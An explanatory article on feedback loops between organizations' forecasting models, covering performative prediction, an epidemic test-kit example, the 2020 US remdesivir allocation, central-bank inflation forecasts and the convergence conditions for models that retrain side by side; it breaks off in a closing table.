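# Feedback loops between organizations: when one agency's forecast changes another agency's data

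## What a feedback loop between organizations is

A feedback loop between organizations forms when one organization acts on a forecast, the action changes the data that a second organization uses, and the second organization's forecasts then change the first's data. Suppose a city health department uses a model to forecast each district's infections for the coming week. The model predicts the most infections in the north, so the department sends extra test kits there. Before the kits arrive, the north and south each have 200 infected residents, and ordinary testing finds one in five of them, so each district records 40 cases. With the extra kits, testing in the north finds two in five, so the north records 80 cases even though it still has 200 infected residents.

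A hospital network in the same city plans its beds and staff with a separate model. It downloads the city's case counts every week, but nobody there knows about the kits. The north's count doubled while the south's stayed level, much as it would in the first days of an outbreak, so the network's forecast for the north goes up. The network opens a fever clinic in the north and tests everyone who walks in. The clinic finds another 20 infections, which brings the north's count to 100. The health department's model is trained on the same counts, so it ranks the north even higher, and more kits go there.

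A *forecast* here is any model's estimate of something that an agency does not yet know and can act on. An *agency* is any organization, public or private, that runs a forecasting model or acts on one. The *training data* are the past records an agency fits its model to, in this case the weekly counts, and *retraining* means fitting the model again on new records. The health department is the *acting agency* because its forecast leads to an action that changes the world or the records. The hospital network is the *learning agency* because it fits its model to the changed records. Once the clinic opens, each organization is both an acting agency and a learning agency.

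The inflated counts affect the network's model in two ways. They are this week's input, and that effect fades soon after the kits leave. At the next retraining, they also become part of the model's training data for the north, and that effect can last much longer.

### Loops inside one model, spillovers and full loops

The health department would have a problem even without the hospital network. Its kits raise the counts its model learns from, so each time the department retrains the model, the north looks worse partly because the department sent more kits there. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this a direct feedback loop, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data. Such loops are hard to analyze, but the people who run the model at least know what it recommended and when. They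 can send some kits at random, or keep the model from influencing part of the data.

A one-way chain between agencies is a *spillover*. Suppose the network had used the inflated counts to plan its beds but had done nothing that altered anyone's records. Its forecasts for the north would be too high, and patients elsewhere might be worse off, but the mistake would never reach the health department. A spillover becomes a *cross-organization loop* when the effect returns to the first agency, as it does here through the fever clinic. Someone who suspects a loop therefore has to show separately that the first agency's action changed the second agency's data and that the second agency's forecast changed something the first agency records.

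Sculley and colleagues described the two-way case as a hidden feedback loop, in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. One of their examples is a web page on which one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. Better product choices change what visitors click, and the review system learns from those clicks. They noted that the two systems can also belong to different companies. If two investment firms each run a model of the stock market, an improvement or a bug in one firm's model can change how the other firm bids and buys. The market connects the firms, so this can happen without a contract, shared code or exchange of data. The investment example is hypothetical, and the paper does not measure how strong such loops are.

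The same engineers warned of "undeclared consumers", systems that take a model's output as input without its owners' knowledge, after someone found it in an accessible file. Even correcting an error in that output can do damage, because a model that has used it for years has adjusted to the error, and an unannounced fix makes its predictions less accurate. Loops are also harder to find when they work slowly, as they do when agencies update their models infrequently.

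### Why the learning agency sees only drift

Each row in the hospital network's data might hold a date, a district and a patient's age, but not the health department's forecast. The doubling in the north could come from a new variant, a cluster in a school, a backlog of late reports or a change in testing, and the network cannot tell which from the counts alone. If it also obtained the number of tests, it would find that more testing explained the rise, but it still would not know that the tests went north because of a forecast based on earlier counts from the same district.

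*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, defines the machine learning term *concept drift* as any change over time in the process that generates the data. External drift comes from outside the model, as when a hospital's population ages, while internal drift, which the review calls performative drift, comes from decisions the model prompted. The review also distinguishes changes in who or what appears in the data from changes in how the features relate to the outcome. The test kits cause the second kind, because the same number of infected people now yields twice as many recorded cases.

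The division by origin works well for one organization but is harder to apply to two. The first doubling is external to the hospital network, since its own model had no part in it, but internal to an observer of both agencies, because a forecast caused it. After the clinic opens, the network causes some of the drift in its own data, by way of the health department's kits. An engineer at the network who asks only whether its model caused the shift would probably answer no, and would be partly wrong.

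Retraining the model, which is the usual response, makes the loop harder to see. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) observe in *Performative Prediction* that decision-makers who ignore the effect of their own predictions see it as ordinary distribution shift and retrain. For the hospital network, retraining seems to work because the new model fits the higher counts. Its errors shrink, and the network no longer has a reason to investigate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare a model that has settled in this way to an echo chamber, because the data that arrive after its deployment give no reason to change it, though a better model may exist. Good accuracy on recent records is therefore weak evidence that there is no loop.

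### Forecasts that come true and forecasts that defeat themselves

A *self-fulfilling* forecast has consequences that make it come true. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that rates a loan applicant as a high risk and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. A *self-defeating* forecast has consequences that make it false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation service that names a small country road as the fastest way home from a concert, and so many drivers take the road that it jams.

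The test kit example doesn't fit either description neatly. The forecast of many cases in the north comes true in the records, although the number of infected people hasn't changed. If the people who test positive then stay at home, infections in the north may even fall while recorded cases rise, making the forecast both self-defeating and self-fulfilling. It therefore matters whether a forecast changes what happens, how hard someone looks, what people choose to report, or the direct inputs to another agency's model.

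The effect can be desirable. Some school districts in the United States predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in this case the institution wants its forecast to change the outcome. The change still makes the model harder to train and evaluate. It would mislead a second agency more if that agency learned from the graduation records without knowing which pupils had received help.

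### From Morgenstern to performative prediction

In 1928, long before machine learning, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that a forecast published with authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. Forecasts of natural events do not have this problem. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that prompts the behavior that makes it true. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) records that Merton illustrated the term with an invented bank run and applied it mainly to racial discrimination.

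Two replies to the pessimists came in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied a market in which suppliers' expectations, and hence the price, depend on the published price forecast. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that draw voters toward the leader or the underdog. All three distinguished a private prediction, which nobody hears, from a public one, which people can react to, and asked whether a public prediction can account for the reaction and still be right.

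Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if no one published a forecast, and that one point of the vote moves to the rival for every four points by which a published forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of 60 percent then produces a result of 57.5 percent and is wrong, but a forecast of 58 percent produces 58 percent. More generally, some published forecast will be correct if the real share changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent. The real share cannot be below a forecast of 0 percent or above a forecast of 100 percent, so the two must be equal at some point.

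The condition about jumps matters. If voters ignored every forecast up to 57 percent but the candidate lost five points after any higher forecast, the result would be either 60 or 55 percent, and no published figure would match its own outcome. Agencies often act in jumps like this, under rules such as "Send the kits to the top-ranked district."

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster in the 1954 argument has to know the whole pattern of people's reactions, including how far they believe the forecast. The correct figure depends on how far they believe it, so a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster ever finds. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow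 class of data.

In Palacio-Vera's own model, if enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when avoiding a jam, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. This holds even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe the forecast. If nearly everyone copies what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a fully believed forecast can come true even though no correct private forecast was available.

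All these arguments concern a single forecaster and a public. They are of little help to the health department, because part of the reaction to its forecast takes place inside the hospital network's model, which the department has never examined.

Machine learning researchers took up the problem late. The field's standard theory assumed that data come from a fixed source that predictions do not affect. The 2015 warning about hidden loops came from engineers concerned with maintenance and had no theory behind it. Perdomo and colleagues supplied a theory in 2020, in the first version of their paper. They coined the term *performative prediction* for prediction that changes the distribution of the data it is about. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize," does something by being spoken. Their central tool is a mapping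 from each model an agency might deploy to the data that would result from deploying it. They used it to work out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list how this framework differs from the economics of the 1950s. The predictions concern individual cases rather than one national figure, and they can alter the features in the data as well as the outcomes. The framework also doesn't assume that the model could have predicted perfectly had its predictions stayed private. The original framework makes the simplifying assumption that the data depend on one deployed model, but the hospital network's data depend on two. Researchers have since extended the theory to several models that share a population.

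Feedback loops between organizations overlap with Goodhart's law, the saying from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but the law doesn't cover all of them. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention borrowers who rearrange their finances to suit a credit model, and a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home as a sign of a promising student. But they point out that data can also change without manipulation, as it did with the drivers on the country road, who only wanted to get home. The same is true of the kits. Nobody in the north gains from a high count, and an audit would find no falsified figures, because all 100 recorded cases are real infections.

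## Tracing how a forecast reaches another agency's records

An analyst can most easily start looking for a cross-organization loop in the learning agency's own data. The hospital network in the earlier example can list the fields its own model uses, though not every forecast other agencies make. For each field, the analyst asks who creates the record, what prompts that person to create it, and whose forecast or allocation rule (a formula for dividing something scarce, such as test kits or vaccines) influences that prompt. The analyst also notes how long the influence takes to reach the record and whether it raises or lowers the number.

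For the hospital network, the answers might look like this:

| Field | Who creates the record, and when | Forecasts that can change it | Delay | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | A test site, when a resident tests positive | The health department's, through the kits; the network's, through the fever clinic | About a week | Up |
| Tests performed | A test site, at every test | The same two | About a week | Up |
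| Emergency visits for fever | A triage nurse, when a patient arrives | The network's, because the clinic draws some patients away | Days | Down |
| Deaths from the infection | A doctor, when certifying a death | Neither directly, though a positive test may lead to earlier treatment | Weeks | Slightly down |

A database manual usually defines a field without explaining why entries increased in a particular week, so the analyst often has to ask the people who run the test sites. Death counts are useful here, even though they arrive late, because neither forecast influences them much. If recorded cases in the north double and deaths do not rise some weeks later, the extra cases probably came from extra testing.

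### Drawing the chain and looking for a way back

The answers can then go into a *causal graph*, a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. In the example, the arrows run from the health department's forecast through the kits and the case counts to the network's forecast, and back through the fever clinic. Drawing each week separately makes a loop appear as a chain from an agency's forecast in one week to its own forecast in a later week. If the chain stops at the network's bed plan, the graph shows a spillover.

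Someone can draw plausible arrows between almost any two agencies in a city, so each arrow needs its own evidence. A delivery log can show that the kits went north, and the network's planning minutes can show that the case counts led it to open the clinic. An analyst should mark which arrows have such evidence and which are only guesses, because one unsupported arrow leaves the whole loop in doubt.

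If an even number of arrows (including zero) reverse the direction of a change, a rise in the forecast eventually leads to a further rise, and the loop is reinforcing. If an odd number do, the loop works against the original rise and is balancing. For example, if people who test positive stay at home, more kits lead to fewer infections, and that one reversal makes the loop balancing. Engineers call these two types positive and negative feedback, but Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that other authors use the same words for desirable and undesirable effects. They also warn that reinforcing loops do not always grow without limit and balancing loops do not always stabilize.

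### Four paths into the records

A forecast can reach a record by four paths, and a single field may lie on more than one of them.

On the *outcome path*, action changes what actually happens, as when people who test positive stay home and infections fall, or when food aid prevents a forecast famine. The records on this path are accurate, so more careful counting would not help the learning agency. It needs to know where the action took place and to estimate what would have happened without it.

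On the *detection path*, the forecast changes how hard someone looks for cases, for example through test kits or police patrols. The recorded cases are real, but they make up a different share of all cases in each place. Correcting for this requires a measure of the search effort. If the network knew that testing found 40% of infections in the north and 20% in the south, it could divide the north's 80 recorded cases by 0.4 and the south's 40 by 0.2, which gives 200 infected residents in each district.

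That correction works only if the analyst identifies the right path from the forecast to the count. Suppose the kits had arrived late and infections in the north had doubled to 400, with testing still finding one in five. The count would again be 80. An analyst who attributed the increase to the kits would divide by 0.4, report 200 and miss half the infections. Now suppose the kits arrived on time and isolation cut the north's infections from 200 to 150. The correction would give the true figure, 150, but a model trained on it would underestimate how fast the infection spreads in the north when nobody sends kits.

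The *reporting path* depends on what people or institutions choose to report. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge, knowing that the hospital offers follow-up care to people its model rates as likely to be readmitted. Collecting more reports of this kind would not help, so either the learning agency has to check them against a record that the reporter cannot alter, or the acting agency has to stop tying the benefit to the report.

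In the *copying path*, one agency's forecast becomes an input or a training label for another agency's model, without any new observation. Suppose the health department publishes a risk score for each neighborhood and the hospital network uses the score to label untested patients as probable infections. When the two models later agree, the agreement looks like independent confirmation, although both rest on the same estimate. The network can fix this only if it knows where each value came from, so that it can leave out the copied values or at least avoid counting them as separate evidence.

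### When a shared cause looks like a loop

An outbreak raises both the health department's counts and the hospital network's admissions. Both forecasts then go up and both agencies respond, so a chart of the two agencies would look much like one produced by a feedback loop. In the causal graph, the outbreak has an arrow to each agency's records, and those two arrows can explain the whole pattern. To establish a spillover or a loop, an analyst has to show that the network's records would have been different in the same outbreak if the health department had issued a different forecast.

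If the north's count rose before the kits arrived, the kits did not cause that rise. A rise after the delivery proves much less, because the health department may have correctly predicted a real outbreak and sent the kits just before it began. The more accurate the department's model is, the harder it is to separate the effect of the kits from the effect of the outbreak.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how the same problem makes a simple calculation fail. In the paper's basic model, the average outcome is the sum of a part that does not depend on the forecast and a feedback coefficient times the current forecast. If the first part stays fixed and the agency retrains without further adjustment, each change in the forecast equals the previous change times the coefficient. The agency can then calculate the coefficient from three successive models. For example, if they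 forecast 100, 150 and 175, the changes are 50 and 25, so the coefficient is 0.5.

The calculation fails when the first part changes over time. Suppose there is no feedback, an outbreak is growing by 20 percent a week, and each new model predicts the previous week's count. Three successive forecasts might be 100, 120 and 144. They change by 20 and then by 24, which gives a coefficient of 24/20, or 1.2, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that a runaway loop was under way. Hardt notes that the ratio cannot isolate the feedback in a changing environment unless the analyst can say something about how both change.

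### How the paths fit published taxonomies

Pagan and colleagues give the most detailed classification of feedback loops and checked it against 24 papers on machine learning and decision-making. They describe a single pipeline that draws a person from a population, measures some of the person's characteristics, predicts an outcome, makes a decision and later adds the result to the training data. They name each loop after the part of the pipeline that the decision changes.

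Two of their loops belong to the outcome path. In an *individual* loop, the decision changes the person, as when recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions. In an *outcome* loop, the decision changes the result without first changing the person's measured features, as the high interest rate did in the earlier loan example. The detection path is closest to their *ML model* loop, in which the decision determines which cases enter the training data. For instance, a lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans.

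Their *sampling* loop has a similar effect on the data, although nobody searches any less. People with a foreign accent may stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands them, which leaves the company with even fewer recordings of them. In a simulation of a video platform, users who were not recommended a particular video left, and newcomers tended to resemble the users who remained. The group with less interest in the video shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps. An agency can lose part of its population in this way even if all its records are accurate.

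A *feature* loop changes an observed stand-in for the thing that matters, such as a credit score, which changes when a borrower repays a loan. This kind of loop can be beneficial, so finding one does not by itself show harm. In another version of the simulation, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but repeated recommendations produced accurate new data that removed most of the bias.

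The reporting path corresponds to what Pagan and colleagues call *adversarial* loops, in which people respond strategically to a decision rule. Their examples include loan applicants who open several lines of credit to improve their scores without becoming any better able to repay. In the 24 papers, they found adversarial versions of only the individual and feature loops. A hospital that inflated its patient count would distort the outcome that a forecaster wants to predict, and their table has no example of an adversarial loop that does this.

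The classification also has no place for the copying path, since a single pipeline contains no second agency whose model could adopt the forecast. Their more general vocabulary, from systems theory, does cover it. Two systems are connected in series when one's output is the other's input, and they form a feedback loop when the second system's output returns to the first.

### The reporting path and remdesivir in 2020

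In 2020, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) divided scarce supplies of remdesivir among the states according to what hospitals reported, and other agencies used the same reports. The Food and Drug Administration authorized the antiviral in May for patients hospitalized with severe COVID-19. HHS's rule treated recent patient counts as an estimate of coming need, which made it a kind of forecast, though not in the usual sense.

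On May 11, HHS asked hospitals to report six counts every week, listed in the American Hospital Association's *HHS Requests Weekly Data from Hospitals to Inform Remdesivir Distribution* (2020). Two were confirmed and suspected COVID-19 patients in the whole hospital, and two were the same groups in intensive care. The others were confirmed patients on ventilators and patients who developed the disease at least 14 days after admission for something else. Hospitals entered the figures in a web portal run by a private company, TeleTracking. HHS had used the same portal in April to direct relief money to hard-hit hospitals, so staff had already seen these reports affect what a hospital received.

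HHS based 80 percent of its remdesivir allocations between May 4 and May 24 on the confirmed or suspected cases in the portal, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS tallies remdesivir allocations to states, territories*. HHS's *Remdesivir for the Commercial Marketplace* (2020) set out the rule for July. Every two weeks, HHS would allocate the available drug to states in proportion to their numbers of hospitalized COVID-19 patients. Each state's health department would then decide how much each hospital could buy, at about $3,200 per course of treatment.

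If a state had 1,000 of the country's 40,000 patients and HHS had 40,000 courses to distribute, the state would get 1,000 courses. If its hospitals reported another 100 suspected patients, it would have 1,100 of 40,100 patients and would get about 1,097 courses, almost one more for every patient added. An individual hospital had less incentive to report suspected patients, because the state might give the extra courses to someone else.

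Hospitals also had some room for judgment. A later version of the federal instructions, HHS's *COVID-19 Guidance for Hospital Reporting and FAQs* (2021), allowed them to count a patient as "suspected" if the patient had not been tested, or had tested negative but still had symptoms. A hospital could therefore have raised its count without making up patients.

#### What changed on July 15

On July 15, 2020, HHS stopped accepting hospital capacity data through the National Healthcare Safety Network, the reporting system of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and began asking hospitals how much remdesivir they had in stock. Hospitals now had to report daily, through TeleTracking or their state. Healthcare IT News' *White House to hospitals* reported that an HHS spokesperson called participation voluntary, although the new guidance made the daily reports the only basis for distributing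 the drug.

HHS also changed the formula. It told NPR that from that day it considered new admissions as well. By late August, HHS's *Update and Guidance on U.S. Government Allocation and Distribution of Remdesivir* (2020) listed four inputs: new adult admissions with confirmed COVID-19, new adult admissions with suspected COVID-19, the amount of remdesivir used, and the amount in stock. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave a slightly different account. According to its *HHS's Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021), the final method used each state's share of confirmed or suspected COVID-19 inpatients over seven days. HHS did not publish the full formula, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much each additional reported patient added to a state's allocation after July 15.

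#### Whether hospitals changed their counts

The GAO audit, the HHS documents and the press coverage establish that hospitals had an incentive to report more patients, but none of them shows a hospital doing so to get more remdesivir. Vermont is the most suggestive case, though deliberate inflation is unlikely there because the state had been turning the drug down since early July, when it had plenty left. In early August, HHS offered Vermont enough for 51 patients, although NPR found that the state's own tally never exceeded 20, even with suspected cases included. HHS attributed the difference to additional suspected cases.

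Supplies also tracked reports less closely than the rule implied. Public Citizen's *States With More Coronavirus Hospitalizations Received Less Remdesivir* compared Ohio and Georgia from July 8 to August 4. Ohio had 2,736 new admissions and received 5,043 courses of the drug, while Georgia had 7,200 new admissions and received 3,334. North Carolina received nothing in the first commercial allocation even though its hospitalizations were rising. A hospital administrator who saw these results would have had little reason to expect more remdesivir for reporting more patients.

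Any incentive for hospitals to inflate their patient counts probably weakened over the summer. According to the HHS figures, states declined about 9 percent of the drug in the first week of commercial allocation and about 40 percent in the sixth. If hospitals did inflate their counts, the ratio of suspected to confirmed patients should have risen while the drug was scarce and fallen as it became plentiful. Someone could check this using the daily reports.

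The allocation did change the records in another way. In *HHS' Last-Minute Order To Hospitals On COVID Data Created Weeks Of Chaos*, HHS told Talking Points Memo that it had switched systems so abruptly because it urgently needed data to allocate that week's remdesivir. Missouri withdrew its hospitalization figures for twelve days, and the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort to compile state data, called the state figures "erratic" and probably too low. The group of reporting hospitals also changed. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reveals COVID-19 hospitalization data website* put it at about 4,500, up from the 3,000 that had reported to the CDC.

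A model trained on data from before and after that date could fit a change in reporting as if it were a change in the epidemic. Because the new system affected many states at once, it could also make unrelated agencies' numbers move together. The remedy depends on which problem occurred. Marking July 15 as a break in the data would help account for the switch but would not correct inflated counts.

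#### Who else used the data

The hospital reports went into HHS Protect, a federal data platform. In *Remarks on HHS Protect*, from July 2020, CDC director Redfield and HHS chief information officer Arrieta said that the CDC, other federal teams, and state and local health departments all had access. HHS officials told GAO that at least five states relied on the platform's hospital data for their own response. The three states GAO interviewed used their own systems instead, which would have protected them from errors that arose only in the federal data, but not from an inflated count that a hospital had sent to both systems.

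Forecasters also used the HHS data. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by the CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst that collected predictions from more than 90 teams. The project scored hospitalization forecasts against the HHS data and encouraged teams to build models using those data. By December 2020, 11 groups were sending the CDC forecasts of hospital admissions, according to the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts*.

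The dates make a full loop unlikely. The Forecast Hub began directing teams to the HHS data in November 2020, after federal allocation of remdesivir had ended on September 30, so those forecasts came too late to affect it. The allocation months could still have entered the training data, because the version of the series published by Carnegie Mellon's Delphi research group (*Department of Health & Human Services*) goes back to December 31, 2019. But the CDC plotted the forecasts against confirmed admissions, which exclude the category where hospitals had the most discretion. At most, the evidence supports a possible spillover from the allocation rule to the forecasters, and the idea that hospitals inflated their counts remains a guess.

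### The copying path between central banks and private forecasters

Central banks raise interest rates to slow inflation, so they need to know where inflation is heading. They draw partly on forecasts from banks, consultancies and other private firms. Those forecasters also have to predict what the central bank will do, so each side's estimate can depend on the other's.

Suppose a central bank wants inflation of 2 percent, and a shock it cannot see will push inflation to 3 percent unless the bank acts. Private forecasters can see the shock, and the bank reacts to how far their forecast exceeds 2 percent. If it takes one point off inflation for each point of excess, the only correct forecast is 2.5 percent, because the half-point excess leads the bank to lower inflation by half a point. If it takes off nine points for each point of excess, the correct forecast is 2.1 percent. This stronger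 response brings inflation closer to the target, but the shock now raises the forecast by only 0.1 points, so it is much harder to detect from the forecast. With this stronger response, an error of 0.05 points in the published forecast would move inflation by almost half a point.

A bank that tried to hold the inflation forecast at exactly 2 percent would face a contradiction. If forecasters published 2 percent, the bank would see no reason to act and inflation would reach 3 percent. If they published 3 percent instead, the bank would prevent the rise and the forecast would be wrong.

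In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) examined this problem in a fuller model, with slowly adjusting prices and shocks to both supply and demand. They showed that strict targeting of private inflation forecasts is typically inconsistent with a *rational expectations equilibrium*, in which people use what they know, including the bank's rule, and make no systematic errors. Policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly too.

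They also found that rules based on forecasts are particularly prone to *indeterminacy*, meaning that more than one set of expectations could prove correct. In an extreme case, firms raise prices in line with published forecasts and the bank responds so weakly that each extra point of forecast inflation adds a full point of actual inflation. A forecast of 2, 3 or 4 percent could then come true, and the economy's underlying condition would not determine which one did.

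These results are theoretical and depend on forecasters understanding the bank's rule. Forecasters who did not anticipate the bank's reaction would still reveal the shock, but their forecasts would keep missing. Bernanke and Woodford accepted that private forecasts may contain useful information, but concluded that a central bank ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes how the Bank of England and the central banks of Sweden, Norway and New Zealand build policy around their own projections. When a central bank publishes its projections, private firms may in turn adjust their forecasts toward them, and a survey of those firms would then partly return the bank's own estimate.

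Copying also connects the companies that develop language models, since a company that trains on web text may be training on the output of other companies' models. Research from 2024, which Hardt reviews, found that repeated training on generated text can degrade a model or remove rare kinds of content, but that fresh or accumulated human data can stabilize it. In a 2026 analysis, Hardt works out when the influence of the starting model disappears under repeated training on a mixture of real and generated data, and how keeping old generated data changes the speed. In a simplified case, each new model perfectly reproduces a training mixture of 20 percent human text and 80 percent text from the previous model. An error in the first model then shrinks by a fifth each round, to about 11 percent of its original size after ten rounds, but would never shrink if the mixture contained no human text.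 A company that trains on other companies' output may not know which case applies, because web pages seldom state which model, if any, wrote them.

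## Calculating whether coupled models settle or run away

In the language model example, each round of training multiplied an error by 0.8, so the error shrank toward zero. Whether any loop settles depends on such a factor. For a single agency, the factor reflects how strongly its model changes its own data. When several agencies share a population, it also reflects how strongly their models change each other's data, so models that would each settle alone can run away when coupled.

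### One model and its own data

A model's *parameters*, written θ (theta), are the numbers an agency adjusts when it fits the model. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the data that would arrive if the agency used the model with parameters θ. In the test kit example, if the model ranks the north higher, more kits go there, so D(θ) contains more cases from the north. An agency seldom knows the whole map, and can only use a model and see what data arrive.

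A *loss function* ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one record z, for example by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, an agency that changes its model changes both the forecasts and the records used to score them. Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish two goals. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

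A simplified version of their coin example shows how a stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest average error. A coin lands heads 70 percent of the time if nobody makes a forecast, and each 10 points of forecast above 50 percent adds 2 points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 75 percent is stable, because it raises the chance to exactly 75 percent. Its average squared error is 0.188. A forecast of 83 percent is too high, because it raises the chance only to about 77 percent, but its average squared error is 0.183. The error is lower because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which more than offsets the error from forecasting too high.

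An agency can test whether its model is stable by retraining it once on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it is much harder to confirm that the model is optimal, because the agency would have to know how well every other model would do on the data its own use would produce.

Three quantities determine whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model:

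- γ (gamma) is the sensitivity of the data. When the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most γ units. The theory measures the move by the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that records would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- β (beta) is the most that a one-unit change in a record can change the slope of the loss.
- α (alpha) is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the loss curves steeply around its lowest point, a small change in the data can't move that point far.

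Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most βγ/α. If this number is below 1, exactly one stable model exists, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. (Perdomo and colleagues write ε for γ and γ for α.) When an agency forecasts an average and scores itself by squared error, β equals α, so the number is just γ. If raising the forecast by 10 cases adds 3 cases to the records, γ is 0.3, and a forecast that starts 10 cases from the stable one is 3 cases away after one round and 0.9 after two.

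The condition is tight in the sense that, for each assumption they removed, Perdomo and colleagues found an example where retraining fails. In one example, the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, so α is zero and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, even if the model barely affects the data. When the condition holds, a weak effect also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one. The distance between them is at most 2Lγ/α, where L is the most the loss can change when a record changes by one unit.

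### Several agencies

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to several agencies that retrain side by side. Agency i chooses a model x_i, and its data come from a distribution D_i(x), where x is the list of all the agencies' models. For example, when several mapping companies forecast travel times on the same roads, the traffic each company measures depends on the routes that all of them recommend. The agencies can also have different data, as universities do when applicants tailor their applications to several admissions rules at once.

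At a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each agency's model is the best fit to its own data, which all the models together produce, so no agency would change its model based on that data alone. At a *Nash equilibrium*, no agency could lower its loss by changing its model while the others kept theirs, even after allowing for how the change would affect its own data.

When an agency adjusts its model slightly, its loss changes both because its forecasts for existing records change and because different records start to arrive. At a Nash equilibrium, these two effects cancel. At a stable equilibrium, the effect of the changed forecasts is zero, and the agencies have ignored the effect of the changed records. If ordinary retraining settles, it settles at a stable equilibrium. Narang and colleagues leave open how either equilibrium compares with the best result the agencies could achieve by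 coordinating.

Their condition for settling combines all the agencies into one number:

ρ = √[(β₁γ₁/α)² + (β₂γ₂/α)² + … + (βₙγₙ/α)²]

Here n is the number of agencies, and γ_i is the sensitivity of agency i's data to changes in any of the agencies' models, including its own. As before, β_i is the sensitivity of the slope of agency i's loss to its data, and α is now a minimum curvature that holds for all agencies jointly. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of joint retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. With one agency, the formula reduces to βγ/α.

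The proof compares two histories that start from lists of models a distance d apart. Agency i's data differ between the histories by at most γ_i × d, so the slope of its loss differs by at most β_iγ_i × d. Combined across agencies by Pythagoras's theorem, the slopes differ by at most √(β₁²γ₁² + … + βₙ²γₙ²) × d. Because the losses have curvature of at least α, a difference in slope moves their lowest points by at most that difference divided by α. After one round of retraining, the two lists are therefore at most ρ × d apart. If ρ is below 1, all histories converge to a single list of models that retraining leaves unchanged.

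In most applications, an agency's loss depends on its own model and data, and other agencies affect that loss only by changing the data. Narang and colleagues show that each agency's own curvature α_i can then replace the shared α. This makes the condition easier to meet, because one agency with a flat loss no longer makes it stricter for the rest.

### A two-agency example

Let the health department and the hospital network each forecast next week's recorded cases at its own test sites, in hundreds. If nobody acted on any forecast, each would record 1, or 100 cases. Forecasts lead to more testing, so the average of each agency's data is

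1 + 0.3 × its own forecast + c × the other agency's forecast

Each week, both agencies retrain by setting their new forecasts to the average of the latest data. The 0.3 is an agency's effect on itself, and c is its effect on the other agency. Since β equals α, each agency's term in the formula is √(0.3² + c²), and ρ is √(2 × (0.3² + c²)).

If c is 0, the forecast settles where it equals 1 plus 0.3 times itself, which is at 1/0.7, or 1.43. Each agency therefore ends up recording 143 cases.

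If c is 0.4, ρ is 0.71 and the theorem guarantees that the forecasts settle. Starting from 143 cases, both agencies' forecasts rise to 200, 240 and 268 in the next three rounds and eventually settle at 333. If c is 0.8, ρ is 1.21 and the theorem no longer guarantees that they settle. Both forecasts go from 143 to 257, 383 and 521, and they reach 1,964 after ten rounds. If two starting points differ by the same amount for both agencies, that difference grows by 10 percent a round. Each agency's effect on itself is still only 0.3, so an audit of either model alone would find it stable. In a real city, the growth would eventually stop when test kits or undetected infections ran out, but the linear model cannot show at what level.

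The forecasts can still settle when ρ is above 1. For linear loops like this one, a result by Hardt gives an exact test. It uses a square table of the effects, with a row for each agency's data and a column for each agency's forecast. The forecasts settle from every starting point exactly when the table's *spectral radius* is below 1. The spectral radius is the size of the table's largest eigenvalue, and in the long run errors grow or shrink by this factor each round. With equal positive cross-effects, it is 0.3 + c, so the forecasts settle for any c below 0.7, whereas the condition that ρ is below 1 guarantees this only for c below about 0.64.

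| Effect on own data | Effects on the other's data | ρ | Spectral radius | What the forecasts do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 0.42 | 0.30 | Settle at 1.43 |
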